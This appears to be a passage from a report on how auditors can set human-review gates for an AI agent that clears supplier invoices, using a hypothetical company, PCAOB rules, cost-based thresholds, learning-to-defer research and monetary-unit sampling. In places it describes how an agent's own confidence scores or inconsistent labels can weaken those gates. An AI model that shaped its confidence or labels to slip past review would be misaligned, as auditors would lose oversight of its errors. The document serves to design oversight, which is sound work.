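In Willig and Schreyer's diagram, the software flags 127 journal entries, and 23 of them reach the auditor. If these entries had come from a test of details under PCAOB rules, she could not ignore the other 104 just because they ranked low. If all 127 needed investigation, she would have to establish whether the 104 indicated errors. If she had selected only the 23, the 104 would belong to the remaining population, along with the 15,293 entries the software never flagged, and she would have to consider the risk in all of them.

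Some commenters on the draft rules asked whether an analysis of a whole population provides enough evidence if it flags nothing. The PCAOB declined to give a general answer. A comparison of quantities invoiced with quantities shipped, for example, uses the company's own data, so the auditor may also need to examine a sample of customers' orders and payments. The FRC cautions that a test of every item may give less conclusive evidence about each one than traditional audit work.

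The PCAOB said its amendments did not deal with matters specific to artificial intelligence, and the amendments don't settle whether an AI agent may investigate a flagged item. They place the duty to investigate on the auditor. The most natural reading is that an agent may gather evidence and propose an answer, but the auditor must be able to defend that answer as her own.

According to the PCAOB, the amendments apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Brackwell's year ends on 31 December, so they first apply to the audit of its 2026 financial year. The main dispute over timing concerned a different paragraph, which requires auditors to evaluate the reliability of electronic information that a company received from outsiders and gave to the auditors. In its *Letter to the PCAOB Requesting Deferral of the Effective Date* (2025), the Center for Audit Quality,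 an American body for the auditing profession, asked for a delay to that paragraph alone. The PCAOB responded with a policy statement and examples, and WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025) still gave the original date that October.

That paragraph also matters for agents. With the duplicate pump invoice, an agent could have closed the exception based on a delivery note that the payables department sent as a file. The auditor would need to know where the file came from and either check whether anyone at the company had changed it or test the controls that should prevent such changes.

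Audit standards may change further. During the PCAOB's 2026 consultation on its priorities, board member George Botic invited views on updating audit standards for AI (Mondaq, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*, 2026). The IAASB proposed revisions to its standards on evidence and on responses to risk in August 2026 (Grant Thornton Malta, *AI And Technology In Audit*, 2026).

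### Ranking exceptions when there are too many

Wrong invoices are rare, so even a good test can flag more correct invoices than wrong ones. Suppose 200 of Brackwell's 200,000 supplier invoices are wrong, and a test flags 95% of the wrong invoices but also 2% of the correct ones. It flags 190 wrong invoices and 3,996 correct ones. A reviewer would open about 22 flagged invoices for each error found.

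In *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing Systems With Thresholding*, Svanberg, Öhman and colleagues (2025) attribute this overload to the combination of rare errors and systems that rely mainly on fixed rules. A rule such as "flag every invoice without an order" treats all the invoices it flags alike, so a reviewer has no basis for deciding which to check first. They propose a machine-learning system with an adjustable threshold that lets internal auditors control how many exceptions they receive, along with methods for interpreting the system's output.

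A team that has time to review 20 exceptions a day can set the threshold to produce 20. This is useful, but it doesn't control how many errors the team misses. Whether the 20 exceptions include the worst errors depends on how well the system ranks the invoices.

Issa and Kogan (2014), in *A predictive ordered logistic regression model as a tool for quality review*, ranked internal auditors' assessments of control risk, not transactions. They used past assessments to find the ones that departed from the normal pattern, so that the auditors' superiors and external auditors could review the most suspicious first. Ordered logistic regression suits this task because it estimates the probability of each grade on an ordered scale, such as low, medium and high. If the model gives a high probability to "high risk" and the internal auditor wrote "low", the assessment is worth reviewing.

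A similar model could compare an agent's decisions with those auditors made in similar cases. It would also learn the auditors' habits, good or bad. For example, if they had rated a weak control as strong for years, the model would flag the first correct rating as suspicious.

*Exception prioritization in the continuous auditing environment* (Li, Chan and Kogan, 2016) proposes a framework for ranking exceptions and evaluates it in an experiment. The framework uses belief functions, which combine evidence and can leave part of one's belief undecided. For example, a matching amount and order number might support a belief of 0.6 that an invoice is a duplicate and 0.1 that it is genuine, with 0.3 left undecided. An ordinary probability of 60% would not distinguish mixed evidence from a lack of evidence. The framework also uses belief revision, which updates these numbers as new evidence arrives,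 and a program that learns rules.

Other work on testing whole populations, including the multidimensional audit data selection framework, also replaces a single pass-or-fail rule with a ranking. Researchers give records suspicion scores based on lists of risk factors, or weight the exceptions that the tests produce. Willig and Schreyer's agent likewise ranks anomalies by both materiality and risk indicators. Combining the two is a sensible way to plan an auditor's day, but it can push the $6,000 payment to the director's company to the bottom of the list. To prevent this, a trigger based on the kind of matter has to work outside the ranking.

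### When the agent is unsure

An uncertainty trigger needs a measure of doubt, and the simplest is a confidence score that the software reports with each result. Vasudevan and Natarajan (2026) show in *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* how misleading such a score can be. They trained a commercial document-reading tool on about 20 credit card statements, then used it to extract the balance, the minimum payment and the due date from 500 statements. Their software compared these figures with the company's internal records. Auditors could filter the resulting exceptions by materiality and confidence.

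The tool's average confidence was 0.781, and only 0.675 for due dates, but nearly all of the figures it extracted seem to have been right. If the scores had been well calibrated, only about 78% would have been. Auditors checked 20 statements by hand and found near-perfect agreement. The comparison with internal records is stronger evidence, because a misread figure would normally have produced a mismatch. The 500 statements produced only six mismatches, all of them genuine differences between the statement and the records.

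A gate that stopped every figure with a confidence below 0.7 would probably have sent many correct due dates to a person. Vasudevan and Natarajan describe the scores as conservative, and excess caution wastes only time. But all the statements came from one issuer and followed much the same template, so the tool might do worse on the varied invoices of Brackwell's suppliers, and its scores might not reflect that. With language models, the FRC is more worried about the opposite error, where a tool sounds confident even when it is wrong, and an uncertainty trigger would not catch that error.

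Another approach is to look for disagreement between separate assessments. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Audit Risk Assessment with Explicit Uncertainty*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used three models to predict whether a company would have to restate its accounts within two years. One model used management's discussion of the year's results, another used 28 financial indicators, and the third used the "critical audit matters", the difficult areas described in the auditor's report. Wang and colleagues call these models agents, but the models are closer to specialised scoring programs than to AI agents that plan their own steps.

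Each model gives a probability p of high risk. The system calculates its uncertainty u from the entropy of that probability, a measure that is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when p is 0% or 100%. It then assigns belief as follows:

- high risk: p × (1 − u)
- low risk: (1 − p) × (1 − u)
- undecided: u

The system measures the conflict between two models by multiplying each model's belief in high risk by the other's belief in low risk, then adding the two products. If the largest conflict among the three pairs of models exceeds 0.3, the system flags the case for human review. Wang and colleagues chose 0.3 using a separate dataset.

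If one model gives a probability of 95% and another 5%, the conflict is about 0.46, and the case goes to a person. At 90% and 10%, the conflict is only about 0.23 because the formula treats both models as fairly uncertain, but most auditors would want to know about a disagreement that large. If all three models give 50%, the conflict is zero, even though none of them favors either outcome. A team using this measure would need another trigger for cases where evidence is missing.

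Wang and colleagues tested the system on 3,200 company-years of American companies' filings from 2019 to 2023, 263 of which led to a restatement. On the held-out 2023 filings, the highest-scoring tenth of cases contained 50% of the restatements, compared with 43% for the best competing system. Combining the models' beliefs also worked better than averaging their probabilities. The test used a single dataset, and nobody has yet tried the system in a live audit. The system also assesses whole companies, so it couldn't be used to decide which of Brackwell's invoices to stop.

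Agreement among the three models was informative but far from conclusive. When all three indicated high risk, 52% of the cases led to a restatement. When all three indicated low risk, only 5% did, but this group contained 2,783 of the 3,200 cases, so it accounted for about 139 restatements, more than half of the total. A gate that stopped only high scores and disagreements would have let all of them pass.

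## Calculating the threshold from error rates and review costs

A review costs money and prevents some harm, so an audit team can decide whether an item should stop at the gate by comparing the two. The comparison uses five quantities:

- x, the amount at stake: the misstatement that would remain if the agent wrongly cleared the item
- p, the probability that the agent wrongly clears it
- d, the probability that a reviewer would catch the error
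- L, the harm that each dollar of undetected misstatement causes
- c, the cost of one review

### Weighing one review against the harm it prevents

If nobody reviews the item, the expected harm is L × p × x. If somebody does, the team pays c, and the expected harm falls to L × p × (1 − d) × x, because reviewers miss some errors. The review is worth its cost when it lowers the total, which happens when

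L × p × d × x > c

Dividing both sides by L × p × d gives the gate threshold for the item, c / (L × p × d).

Suppose a reviewer of Brackwell's invoices costs $150 an hour and spends 24 minutes on each invoice, so each review costs $60 (c = $60). The team believes that a dollar of undetected misstatement does 50 cents of harm (L = 0.5) and that a reviewer would catch four out of five errors (d = 0.8). The threshold is then $150 divided by p.

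| Probability that the agent wrongly clears the item | Gate threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | $150,000 |
| 1% | $15,000 |
| 10% | $1,500 |

*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) derives the same kind of threshold for banks. Stopping a transfer has a fixed administrative cost, whether or not the transfer is fraudulent, because staff must investigate it and contact the customer. Letting a fraudulent transfer through costs the bank the full amount transferred. The bank should therefore stop a transfer when the probability of fraud exceeds the administrative cost divided by the transfer amount. In the paper's example, a €1,000 transfer has a 10% probability of fraud. Letting it through has an expected cost of €100 and stopping it costs €10, so the bank should stop it, even though nine out of ten such transfers are legitimate.

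This is the audit rule with L and d both equal to 1. L = 1 is a natural choice for a bank, which loses €1,000 when a thief takes €1,000. L is much harder to choose for an audit, because a $1,000 misstatement isn't a $1,000 loss to anyone in particular.

Under this rule, a fixed threshold suits every item only if p, d, L and c are the same for all of them, or vary in ways that cancel out. If Brackwell's team reviews everything at or above $50,000, it is acting as if p were 0.3% for every invoice, since $150 divided by 0.3% is $50,000. For invoices from new suppliers, where the agent might be wrong 2% of the time, the threshold should be $7,500.

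The formula doesn't use any of Brackwell's materiality amounts, so there is no reason to expect the threshold to match one of them. If better software halved review time, the threshold would halve, but overall materiality would stay at $1m. Materiality could still affect the threshold indirectly through L, because a dollar of error probably does less harm in a larger company.

### When there isn't time for every worthwhile review

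Suppose the agent proposes to clear six invoices. The last column shows the expected harm that reviewing each one would prevent.

| Invoice | x | p | d | L × p × d × x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible duplicate with no second delivery note | $12,000 | 10% | 0.8 | $480 |
| First invoice from a new supplier | $30,000 | 2% | 0.8 | $240 |
| Annual software licence | $70,000 | 0.5% | 0.8 | $140 |
| Delivery note that may be forged | $40,000 | 5% | 0.1 | $100 |
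| Steel from a long-standing supplier | $180,000 | 0.1% | 0.8 | $72 |
| Freight | $8,000 | 1% | 0.8 | $32 |

A review costs $60, so the first five items are worth reviewing. If the team has time for only K reviews of equal length, it should review the K items with the highest values in the last column. With K = 2, these are the possible duplicate and the new supplier, and reviewing them prevents an expected $720 of harm. Under a $50,000 gate, the team would instead review the licence and the steel, which would prevent an expected $212.

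Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, prove a general version of this rule. They assume that people can handle at most a given share of the cases and that a model decides the rest. Under the best policy, a person decides every case where the model's expected loss exceeds the person's by more than a threshold. The threshold rises until the number of cases sent to people fits the time available. In the audit example, this difference in expected loss is L × p × d × x.

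When there isn't time for every review worth more than $60, the cut-off rises from c to the value of the last review that reviewers have time for. Suppose one reviewer does 20 reviews a day, and the day's possible reviews, ranked by value, are worth $2,400 divided by their rank, so the first is worth $2,400 and the second $1,200. The twentieth is worth $120, which raises the threshold for items with p = 1% from $15,000 to $30,000.

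| Reviewers | Harm prevented by the last one added, per day | Cost per day | Net gain from adding that reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8,635 | $1,200 | $7,435 |
| 2 | $1,634 | $1,200 | $434 |
| 3 | $963 | $1,200 | −$237 |

Brackwell's auditor should hire the second reviewer but not the third. The fortieth item is worth exactly $60, which is where review would have stopped under the simple rule. Returns diminish whenever the team reviews the most valuable items first. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the same pattern in automatic classification, where each additional case the system declines to classify reduces errors by less. The slope of the curve relating errors to unclassified cases equals the threshold at which the system declines to classify a case.

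When reviews take different amounts of time, ranking items by value per minute of review is usually close enough. It can fail near the end of the day, when few reviews fit in the time left. With an hour left, a 50-minute review worth $500 has the highest value per minute, but two 30-minute reviews worth $280 each would fit into the hour and prevent $560 in losses. Choosing the most valuable set of reviews that fits in a limited time is called a knapsack problem.

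Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a score for choosing which AI-written answers to review. The score multiplies the risk that an answer is wrong by its impact and by how easily a reviewer could correct it, then divides by review cost, although every review in their main test cost the same. They built 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, and allowed 144 reviews. Nearly all the answers chosen were wrong, whether ranked by risk alone or by the score. But about 102 of the answers chosen by the score could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with 43 of those chosen by risk.

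Despite this improvement, Park and colleagues' score left more severity-weighted error unreviewed than risk alone did, and in one run it sent reviewers none of the answers that overstated the scope of their evidence. They had assigned ease of correction by type of error, and the types they considered most serious were also harder to correct. An audit team that ranks by d could make the same mistake. The invoice with the possibly forged delivery note has a low d because a reviewer at a desk would probably not detect the forgery. If calling the supplier cost $200 and raised d to 0.9, it would prevent $900 of expected harm, so the team would do better to change the review than to clear the invoice.

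*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds the cost of waiting to the cost of review, so the best threshold depends on the backlog. Suppose each waiting item costs Brackwell's team $1 for every 24 minutes it waits, and 20 items are already in the queue. One more item will wait for 21 reviews, including its own, and cost an extra $21. That brings the cost of its review to $81 and raises the threshold at p = 1% from $15,000 to $20,250. This calculation ignores items that arrive later, but the paper's method includes them.

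### The reject option and learning to defer

Comparing these costs is older than AI agents. To find the best way for a machine to recognise printed characters, Chow (1957) gave weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, in which the machine declines to name the character. He developed the theory in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Under his rule, now called the reject option, a system declines to answer when the expected cost of its best answer exceeds the cost of declining.

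*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers, where an error costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.2. The system answers only if one of the two has a probability above 80%, so it makes the same decision at 88% as at 96%. Similarly, Brackwell's gate should stop a $15,000 invoice if p is above 1%, whether p is 3% or 6%, so the team needs accurate estimates only near the cut-off.

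Chow's rule assigns a fixed cost to each rejection, regardless of what happens next. In an audit, a person then decides the case and may also be wrong. Research on learning to defer takes that person's accuracy into account. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) presents a training method for this and proves that the ideal solution to the training problem is also the best division of cases between the system and one expert.

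Medicine provides the clearest example of how much a good division of work between an algorithm and people can reduce errors. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) studied photographs of the eye that show whether diabetes has damaged the retina. Doctors had an error rate of about 5.5%, compared with about 4% for an algorithm that read every photograph. Giving some photographs to the algorithm and the rest to doctors reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs but many on a small group, and giving it the easy ones left doctors time to provide several opinions on the others. So an agent that outperforms reviewers on average may still need them for some items.

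A second opinion can also reduce accuracy. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports a test in which a small language model was right on 92.7% of 1,218 prompts. Passing the 10% it was least confident about to a larger model raised the combined accuracy to 93.4%. Passing on 50% lowered it to 87.7%, because the larger model was right only 87.5% of the time when it answered every prompt. A human reviewer who overturns correct clearances would do similar damage, which the simple rule leaves out. If reviewers wrongly overturn 1% of correct clearances and each mistake costs $500 to fix, a review costs about $65 instead of $60.

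Two items with the same p can also differ in whether help would do any good. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by stopping AI agents partway through tasks in a simulated environment and comparing the results of continuing, handing the task to an expert program and quitting. Among cases with a predicted risk of failure above 70%, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%, so a monitor trained to predict failure could not identify which cases to hand over. When the researchers trained the same kind of monitor to predict the value of the handover, the average shortfall from the best available choice fell from 0.51 to 0.09. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning problems, where the available help was weaker or the risk score was already sufficient. For an audit, the finding supports estimating d for each kind of item instead of using 0.8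 for everything.

Teams of reviewers also have to decide who gets each item. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, estimated the probability that each of nine fraud analysts would judge an alert correctly, then assigned the alerts to minimise the total cost of errors within each analyst's capacity. This reduced the cost by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. The analysts were simulated, so the result shows that the method can work but doesn't establish how much a real team would save. When one analyst is better than her colleagues at everything but can't take every case, *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) suggests that she should ideally get only the hardest ones, where the others are most likely to err.

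Researchers disagree about whether to train the model specifically for the cases it will decide without a reviewer. Okati and colleagues show that a model trained on every case may do worse on those cases than one trained for them. Alves and colleagues object that a model trained only for its own cases will do badly on the difficult ones if reviewers are unavailable. This is a strong objection for audit teams, whose reviewers may be unavailable in busy seasons.

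### Whether p can be trusted

The rule multiplies p by money, so p has to be calibrated. If the team gives 1,000 clearances a p of 1%, about 10 of them should be wrong. Choosing the K best items by L × p × d × x only requires p to be proportional to the true probability, but ranking items in the right order by p is not always enough. If the score gives 2% to items whose true rate is 0.2% and 4% to items whose true rate is 4%, the ranking by p is right but the ranking by L × p × d × x can be wrong.

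The probability must also refer to the right event. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) makes this point about scientific decisions, where a confidence score might refer to whether a chosen action is correct or to whether a set of options includes a suitable one. An agent can assign a 99% probability to having read an invoice correctly and still be wrong to clear it if the goods never arrived.

The overcautious document-reading tool that Vasudevan and Natarajan tested had an average confidence of 0.781. If Brackwell's team used the remaining 0.219 as p, the threshold would be about $685, less than the average of Brackwell's smaller invoices. If the agent actually cleared 0.5% of items wrongly, the threshold should be $30,000.

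Scores can still separate safe items from doubtful ones. In the test from *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, the small model was wrong on 7.3% of all prompts but on only 2.6% of the 80% it was most confident about, which implies an error rate of about 26% on the rest. Using these rates as p gives thresholds of roughly $5,900 for the confident group and $570 for the rest.

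The error rate p is hardest to estimate where the agent makes the fewest errors. Suppose auditors recheck 1,000 clearances of routine steel invoices and find no errors. They would get this result about 37% of the time if the true rate were 0.1%, and about 5% of the time if it were 0.3%. The result is therefore compatible with a threshold of $150,000 and, though less so, with one of $50,000.

The gate also limits the evidence about its own mistakes because, as Saketos and colleagues point out, a system gets feedback on an answer only if an expert reviews it. If a few lucky results make p look low for a type of invoice, the agent will clear all invoices of that type, and no reviewer will find the errors that would correct the estimate. To guard against this, their method uses a pessimistic estimate until enough reviews have come in. Brackwell's team could do the same by starting new types of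 invoice at a p of 10% and lowering it as results arrive.

Even a good estimation method will leave some error in p. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and that separate thresholds for different classes can improve the trade-off.

### Harm that is hard to state, and reviewers who tire

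L has no market price. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) notes that the cost of rejection can be hard to define when its units differ from those of the cost of an error. In an audit, c is the wages an accounting firm pays for review, while L covers investors' bad decisions, the company's cost of correcting its accounts and perhaps a fine. Because the firm pays for the review and other people bear much of the harm, the firm has a reason to choose a low L. At p = 1%, reducing L from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the threshold from $15,000 to $150,000.

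A team can state the cost of a rejection, set the highest error rate it will accept among cleared cases, or set the share of cases that the system must decide. Franc and colleagues prove that all three lead to the same kind of rule, which ranks cases by expected loss and sends those above a cutoff to review. An audit team that can't agree on L can therefore fix the number of reviews instead. If L is the same for every item, it doesn't affect the ranking.

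The team is then still choosing a value of L without stating it. If the last invoice a team reviews has p × d × x equal to $40, a $60 review of it makes sense only if L is at least 1.5. Calculating this value afterwards lets the partner in charge judge whether it is reasonable. L can also differ by type of payment, since a $6,000 payment to a director's company may do more harm per dollar than a $6,000 freight bill.

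The rule treats d as fixed, but a reviewer's accuracy can fall as the day goes on. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models reviewers who improve during a short warm-up and then decline. In one of its curves, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%. A system trained to account for this did better than systems that treated accuracy as constant. The reviewers were simulated and the tasks were image classification, so the curves don't show how quickly auditors tire.

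They do show why K can be too large. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the errors when she does 20 reviews a day, but only 50% when she does 30. If the items are of equal value, 20 reviews prevent as much harm as 16 perfect ones, and 30 prevent only as much as 15. The extra reviews make her more likely to miss errors in the other items, and the $60 doesn't include that harm.

L × x also makes harm proportional to the error, but actual harm may jump when the error reaches a materiality threshold. If H(x) is the harm from an error of size x, review is worthwhile when p × d × H(x) exceeds c. Suppose an error of $1m or more would force Brackwell to reissue its accounts at an extra cost of $3m. A $900,000 error would do $450,000 of harm, and a $1.1m error would do $3.55m. Reviewing the smaller item is worthwhile if the agent is wrong more than once in 6,000 cases, and the larger one if it is wrong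 more than once in about 47,000.

The jump can come at a much smaller amount, as with the $40,000 error that hid a breach of Brackwell's loan agreement. Several cleared items can also together exceed a limit, which no rule for single items can prevent.

### The case for a simple fixed amount

Given these difficulties, a team could reasonably review every invoice of $50,000 or more instead of using the formula. An audit committee can understand that rule in one sentence. An inspector can sort the year's invoices by amount and check that each one at or above the threshold has a sign-off. To inspect a gate based on p, she would need the estimate in force when each invoice was cleared, the version of the model that produced it and evidence that the model was calibrated.

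A fixed amount also applies the same rule to invoices of equal value, whatever the month or the team on duty. The agent can't influence it, whereas an estimate of p based on the agent's own confidence would be too low for the items it had confidently misjudged.

The formula is also less precise than it looks. If the team's estimates of p and L are each too low by a factor of three, the threshold is nine times too high. A fixed threshold that is wrong by a factor of two may do better. The loss from using a fixed threshold depends on how widely p varies. It was large in the six-invoice example because p ranged from 0.1% to 10%.

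A workable compromise is to use the formula to set a few fixed amounts, one for each category that software can identify without relying on the agent's output. With the figures above, Brackwell's team might choose $50,000 for established suppliers, $7,500 for new ones and $1,500 for invoices with a missing document. The team should record the values of p, d, L and c behind each amount so that an inspector can challenge them. The categories need fixed definitions, because a clerk who can mark a supplier as "established" can raise its threshold from $7,500 to $50,000.

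## Small errors that add up, and thresholds that move during the year

At Brackwell, the agent clears supplier invoices below the $50,000 gate without human review, and these total $240m. Suppose 2,000 of them each overstate what Brackwell owes by $600. Together they overstate its purchases by $1.2m, which is more than its overall materiality of $1m.

The cause might be a freight surcharge. Brackwell's new contract with a group of parts suppliers ended a $600 surcharge in January, but the suppliers keep billing it. Each time, the agent notices that the invoice is $600 higher than the purchase order, treats the difference as too small to matter and closes the exception.

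Comparing the cost of each review with the harm it prevents wouldn't help either, because that rule treats every invoice as a separate case. With the values used earlier for Brackwell, a possible $600 error justifies a $60 review only if the agent is wrong at least a quarter of the time. But a reviewer who recognised the surcharge on one invoice could use the software to find the other 1,999, so a single review could lead to the correction of $1.2m.

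### Errors that repeat and errors that cancel

Suppose instead that each of the 2,000 invoices is off by $600 because of an unrelated typing error, and is as likely to be too low as too high. The expected total error is then zero, with a standard deviation (roughly, its typical distance from zero) of $600 × √2,000, or about $26,800. The total would be within about $53,000 of zero in 95% of years, and would practically never reach $1m.

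Most real errors fall somewhere between these two cases. If n errors each have a standard deviation of s, and every pair has a correlation of r, the standard deviation of their total is s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × r)). For 2,000 errors of $600, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|
| 0 | $26,800 |
| 0.01 | $123,000 |
| 0.1 | $380,000 |
| 1 | $1,200,000 |

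An auditor comparing a few dozen invoices would not notice a correlation of 0.01, but that correlation makes the total more than four times as variable.

Independent errors also add up if they tend to go in one direction. If 55% of the typing errors were too high and 45% too low, the expected total would be $120,000. Some imbalance toward overpayment is likely, because a supplier will usually complain when Brackwell pays too little and may keep quiet when it pays too much.

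An agent's mistakes are likely to resemble the surcharge error more than the typing errors. Twenty clerks would misread contracts in different ways, and some of their errors would offset each other. One agent applies the same model and instructions to every invoice, so if it misjudges one surcharge, it will probably misjudge the rest. A new version of the model could introduce or remove such an error overnight. A clerk with a wrong instruction also repeats mistakes, but she handles fewer invoices. But auditors have many chances to find a repeated error, and they can then locate every instance with one search.

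Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023), which covers audits of EU funding programmes, auditors project the random errors in a sample to the whole population and add systemic errors separately once they have established how far those errors extend. The AUASB, Australia's audit standard-setter, reserves the word "anomaly" for a misstatement that is demonstrably unrepresentative of the population, so an agent couldn't dismiss the first surcharge as an anomaly just because it hadn't seen another.

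Auditors also have to be careful when overstatements and understatements offset each other. The GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), the U.S. Government Accountability Office's method for auditing federal agencies, says that offsetting misstatements within one account may be appropriate, but only after the auditor has considered the risk of further undetected ones. Suppose Brackwell's payables contain $900,000 of overstatements and $850,000 of understatements. The net error is only $50,000, but if the two have different causes, it could grow quickly once one cause stops. Audit software should therefore keep separate totals for overstatements and understatements.

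### Grouping by cause and keeping a running total

If the software groups exceptions by cause, the team can set an approval gate on each group's total. With eight surcharges each working day and a $50,000 limit on any one cause, the 84th surcharge pushes the total past the limit on the eleventh day and stops the group for review. A person then investigates the surcharge once, and her decision applies to every invoice in the group.

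The agent's explanations are a weak basis for grouping exceptions. If it labels half the surcharges "freight" and half "price difference", each group takes twice as long to reach the limit. The software should also group exceptions by facts that don't depend on the agent's judgement, such as the supplier, the clerk who entered the invoice and the exact size of the difference. For example, 84 differences of exactly $600 should be reviewed even if the agent gives them different labels.

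The reviewer still has to find out why the errors occurred. Under *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, auditors should consider whether misstatements come from fraud or error, and whether an error reflects a misunderstood instruction or carelessness. If the suppliers forgot about the new contract, a letter may be enough. If a Brackwell employee is taking a share of the surcharges, the auditor has to look at everything else that employee handles.

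A running total combines the groups. The PCAOB requires this total to include the auditor's best estimate of the total misstatement in the accounts she tested, so if she estimates $250,000 of errors from a sample, she adds $250,000, not just the few hundred dollars she found in the sample. She also cannot drop the surcharges one at a time as clearly trivial, because together they exceed overall materiality.

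The total of uncorrected misstatements needs attention well before it reaches overall materiality. If Brackwell's total is $800,000, another $200,000 in undetected misstatements would bring it to that threshold. When the total approaches materiality, the PCAOB expects the auditor to consider the risk that undetected misstatements would push it over and, if that risk is too high, to do more testing or make sure management has corrected the accounts.

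Continuous auditing gives management more opportunities to correct errors and to choose which ones to correct. Removing the surcharges would raise Brackwell's profit, while recording the $300,000 roof repair would lower it. The PCAOB's examples of management bias include correcting only the errors that understate earnings. Under the manual, GAO auditors summarize both corrected and uncorrected misstatements, which would make such a pattern easier to see.

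### Sampling below the gate

Grouping and running totals work only on errors that a person or system has detected. Suppose Brackwell's purchase orders also include the old surcharge. The order, invoice and delivery note would then match, so the agent would raise no exception. To find the error, a person would have to compare an invoice with the contract.

Reviewing the 600 large invoices wouldn't reveal it. The GAO manual explains that results for items an auditor picked because of their size apply only to those items, and that projecting them to the untested remainder is incorrect. The auditor needs separate evidence about the remainder unless it is immaterial in total or other work has already given her enough assurance. At Brackwell the remainder is $240m. In the manual's example, an auditor examines every inventory item above $10m and samples the rest, so she can reach a conclusion about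 both.

Monetary-unit sampling is a common way to take such a sample. It treats each dollar as a separate unit, so an invoice's chance of selection is proportional to its amount. The number of selections is

n = F × B / T

where B is the total recorded amount, T is tolerable misstatement and F is a factor that depends on the required confidence. For 95% confidence with no errors expected, F is about 3.0. Brackwell's auditor therefore needs 3.0 × $240m / $750,000, or 960 selections.

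To choose them, the software lists the invoices and keeps a running total of their amounts. Dividing $240m by 960 gives an interval of $250,000. The software picks a random starting point in the first $250,000, say dollar 137,000, and selects the invoice that contains it. It then selects the invoices containing dollars 387,000, 637,000 and so on. A $25,000 invoice has a 10% chance of selection, and a $1,200 invoice about 0.5%.

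The factor of 3.0 comes from the chance that the sample misses a serious problem. If $750,000 of the $240m were wrong, the error rate would be 0.3125%. The chance that 960 randomly chosen dollars would all be correct is then 0.996875 to the power of 960, or just under 5%. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), a paper about checking what automated selection leaves out, calls this the rule of three. Under this rule, ruling out an error rate of ε with 95% confidence takes about 3/ε checks with no errors found. The paper's exact formula gives 958 checks for Brackwell.

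If the sample contains no errors, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the small invoices are overstated by no more than $750,000 in total, though the accounts may still contain errors.

The sample would almost certainly find the surcharge if the reviewers could recognise it. Suppose the 2,000 affected invoices average $1,200 and so account for 1% of the $240m. On average, 9.6 of the 960 selections would then be affected invoices, and the chance of selecting none is about one in 15,000. Half of each affected invoice is wrong, so each one selected adds half the $250,000 sampling interval, or $125,000, to the projected error. The expected projection is therefore $1.2m, which is the true error.

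Even one such invoice would be a problem for the auditor, because she planned for none. The projected error would be only $125,000, but the usual upper limit, which allows for sampling uncertainty, would be about $970,000. This is above tolerable misstatement, so she would have to investigate further. An auditor who expects some errors should plan a larger sample.

### How much risk remains in the unreviewed invoices

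The 960 reviews, about four invoices a day, would take 384 hours over the year and cost $57,600 at $60 each. This is affordable, but the estimate depends on several assumptions.

| Assumption | Factor | Tolerable misstatement | Selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.0 | $750,000 | 960 |
| Allowance kept for errors in the large invoices | 3.0 | $640,000 | 1,125 |
| Reviewers recognise only 80% of errors | 3.75 | $750,000 | 1,200 |
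| Other tests justify 90% confidence | 2.3 | $750,000 | 736 |

The second row follows a rule in the PCAOB's *AS 2315*. Auditors who sample only part of an account should ordinarily use a lower tolerable misstatement for that part, because the rest may contain errors too. For example, reviewers could overlook an error in the 600 large invoices.

The third row concerns what the PCAOB calls nonsampling risk. An auditor may fail to recognise a misstatement in a document she examines, and examining every document wouldn't solve this problem. A larger sample can make up for reviewers who miss errors at random, but not for reviewers who never open the contract, since they would miss the surcharge on all 1,200 invoices.

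Because she has other evidence, the auditor in the last row accepts a 10% risk that the sample will miss a problem. If her other tests would independently catch a material error half the time, the combined risk is still 5%. She shouldn't count the agent's clearances as other evidence without good reason, because the sample is there partly to find the agent's mistakes, and tests that rely on the same agent may repeat them.

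Auditors need more checks to draw separate conclusions about different groups of invoices. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits* divides the permitted risk equally among conclusions that must all hold at once. To rule out a 10% error rate, a single group needs 29 checks with no errors found, while each of ten groups needs 51. With ten groups, Brackwell's factor would rise from 3.0 to 5.3 for each group.

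The June 2026 revision of the GAO manual divides the quantitative part of "audit exposure" into uncorrected misstatements, untested amounts and the imprecision of samples. If Brackwell's auditor relied on the $50,000 gate alone, the untested amounts would include the whole $240m. The sample lets her replace that figure with a limit on how large the overstatement is likely to be.

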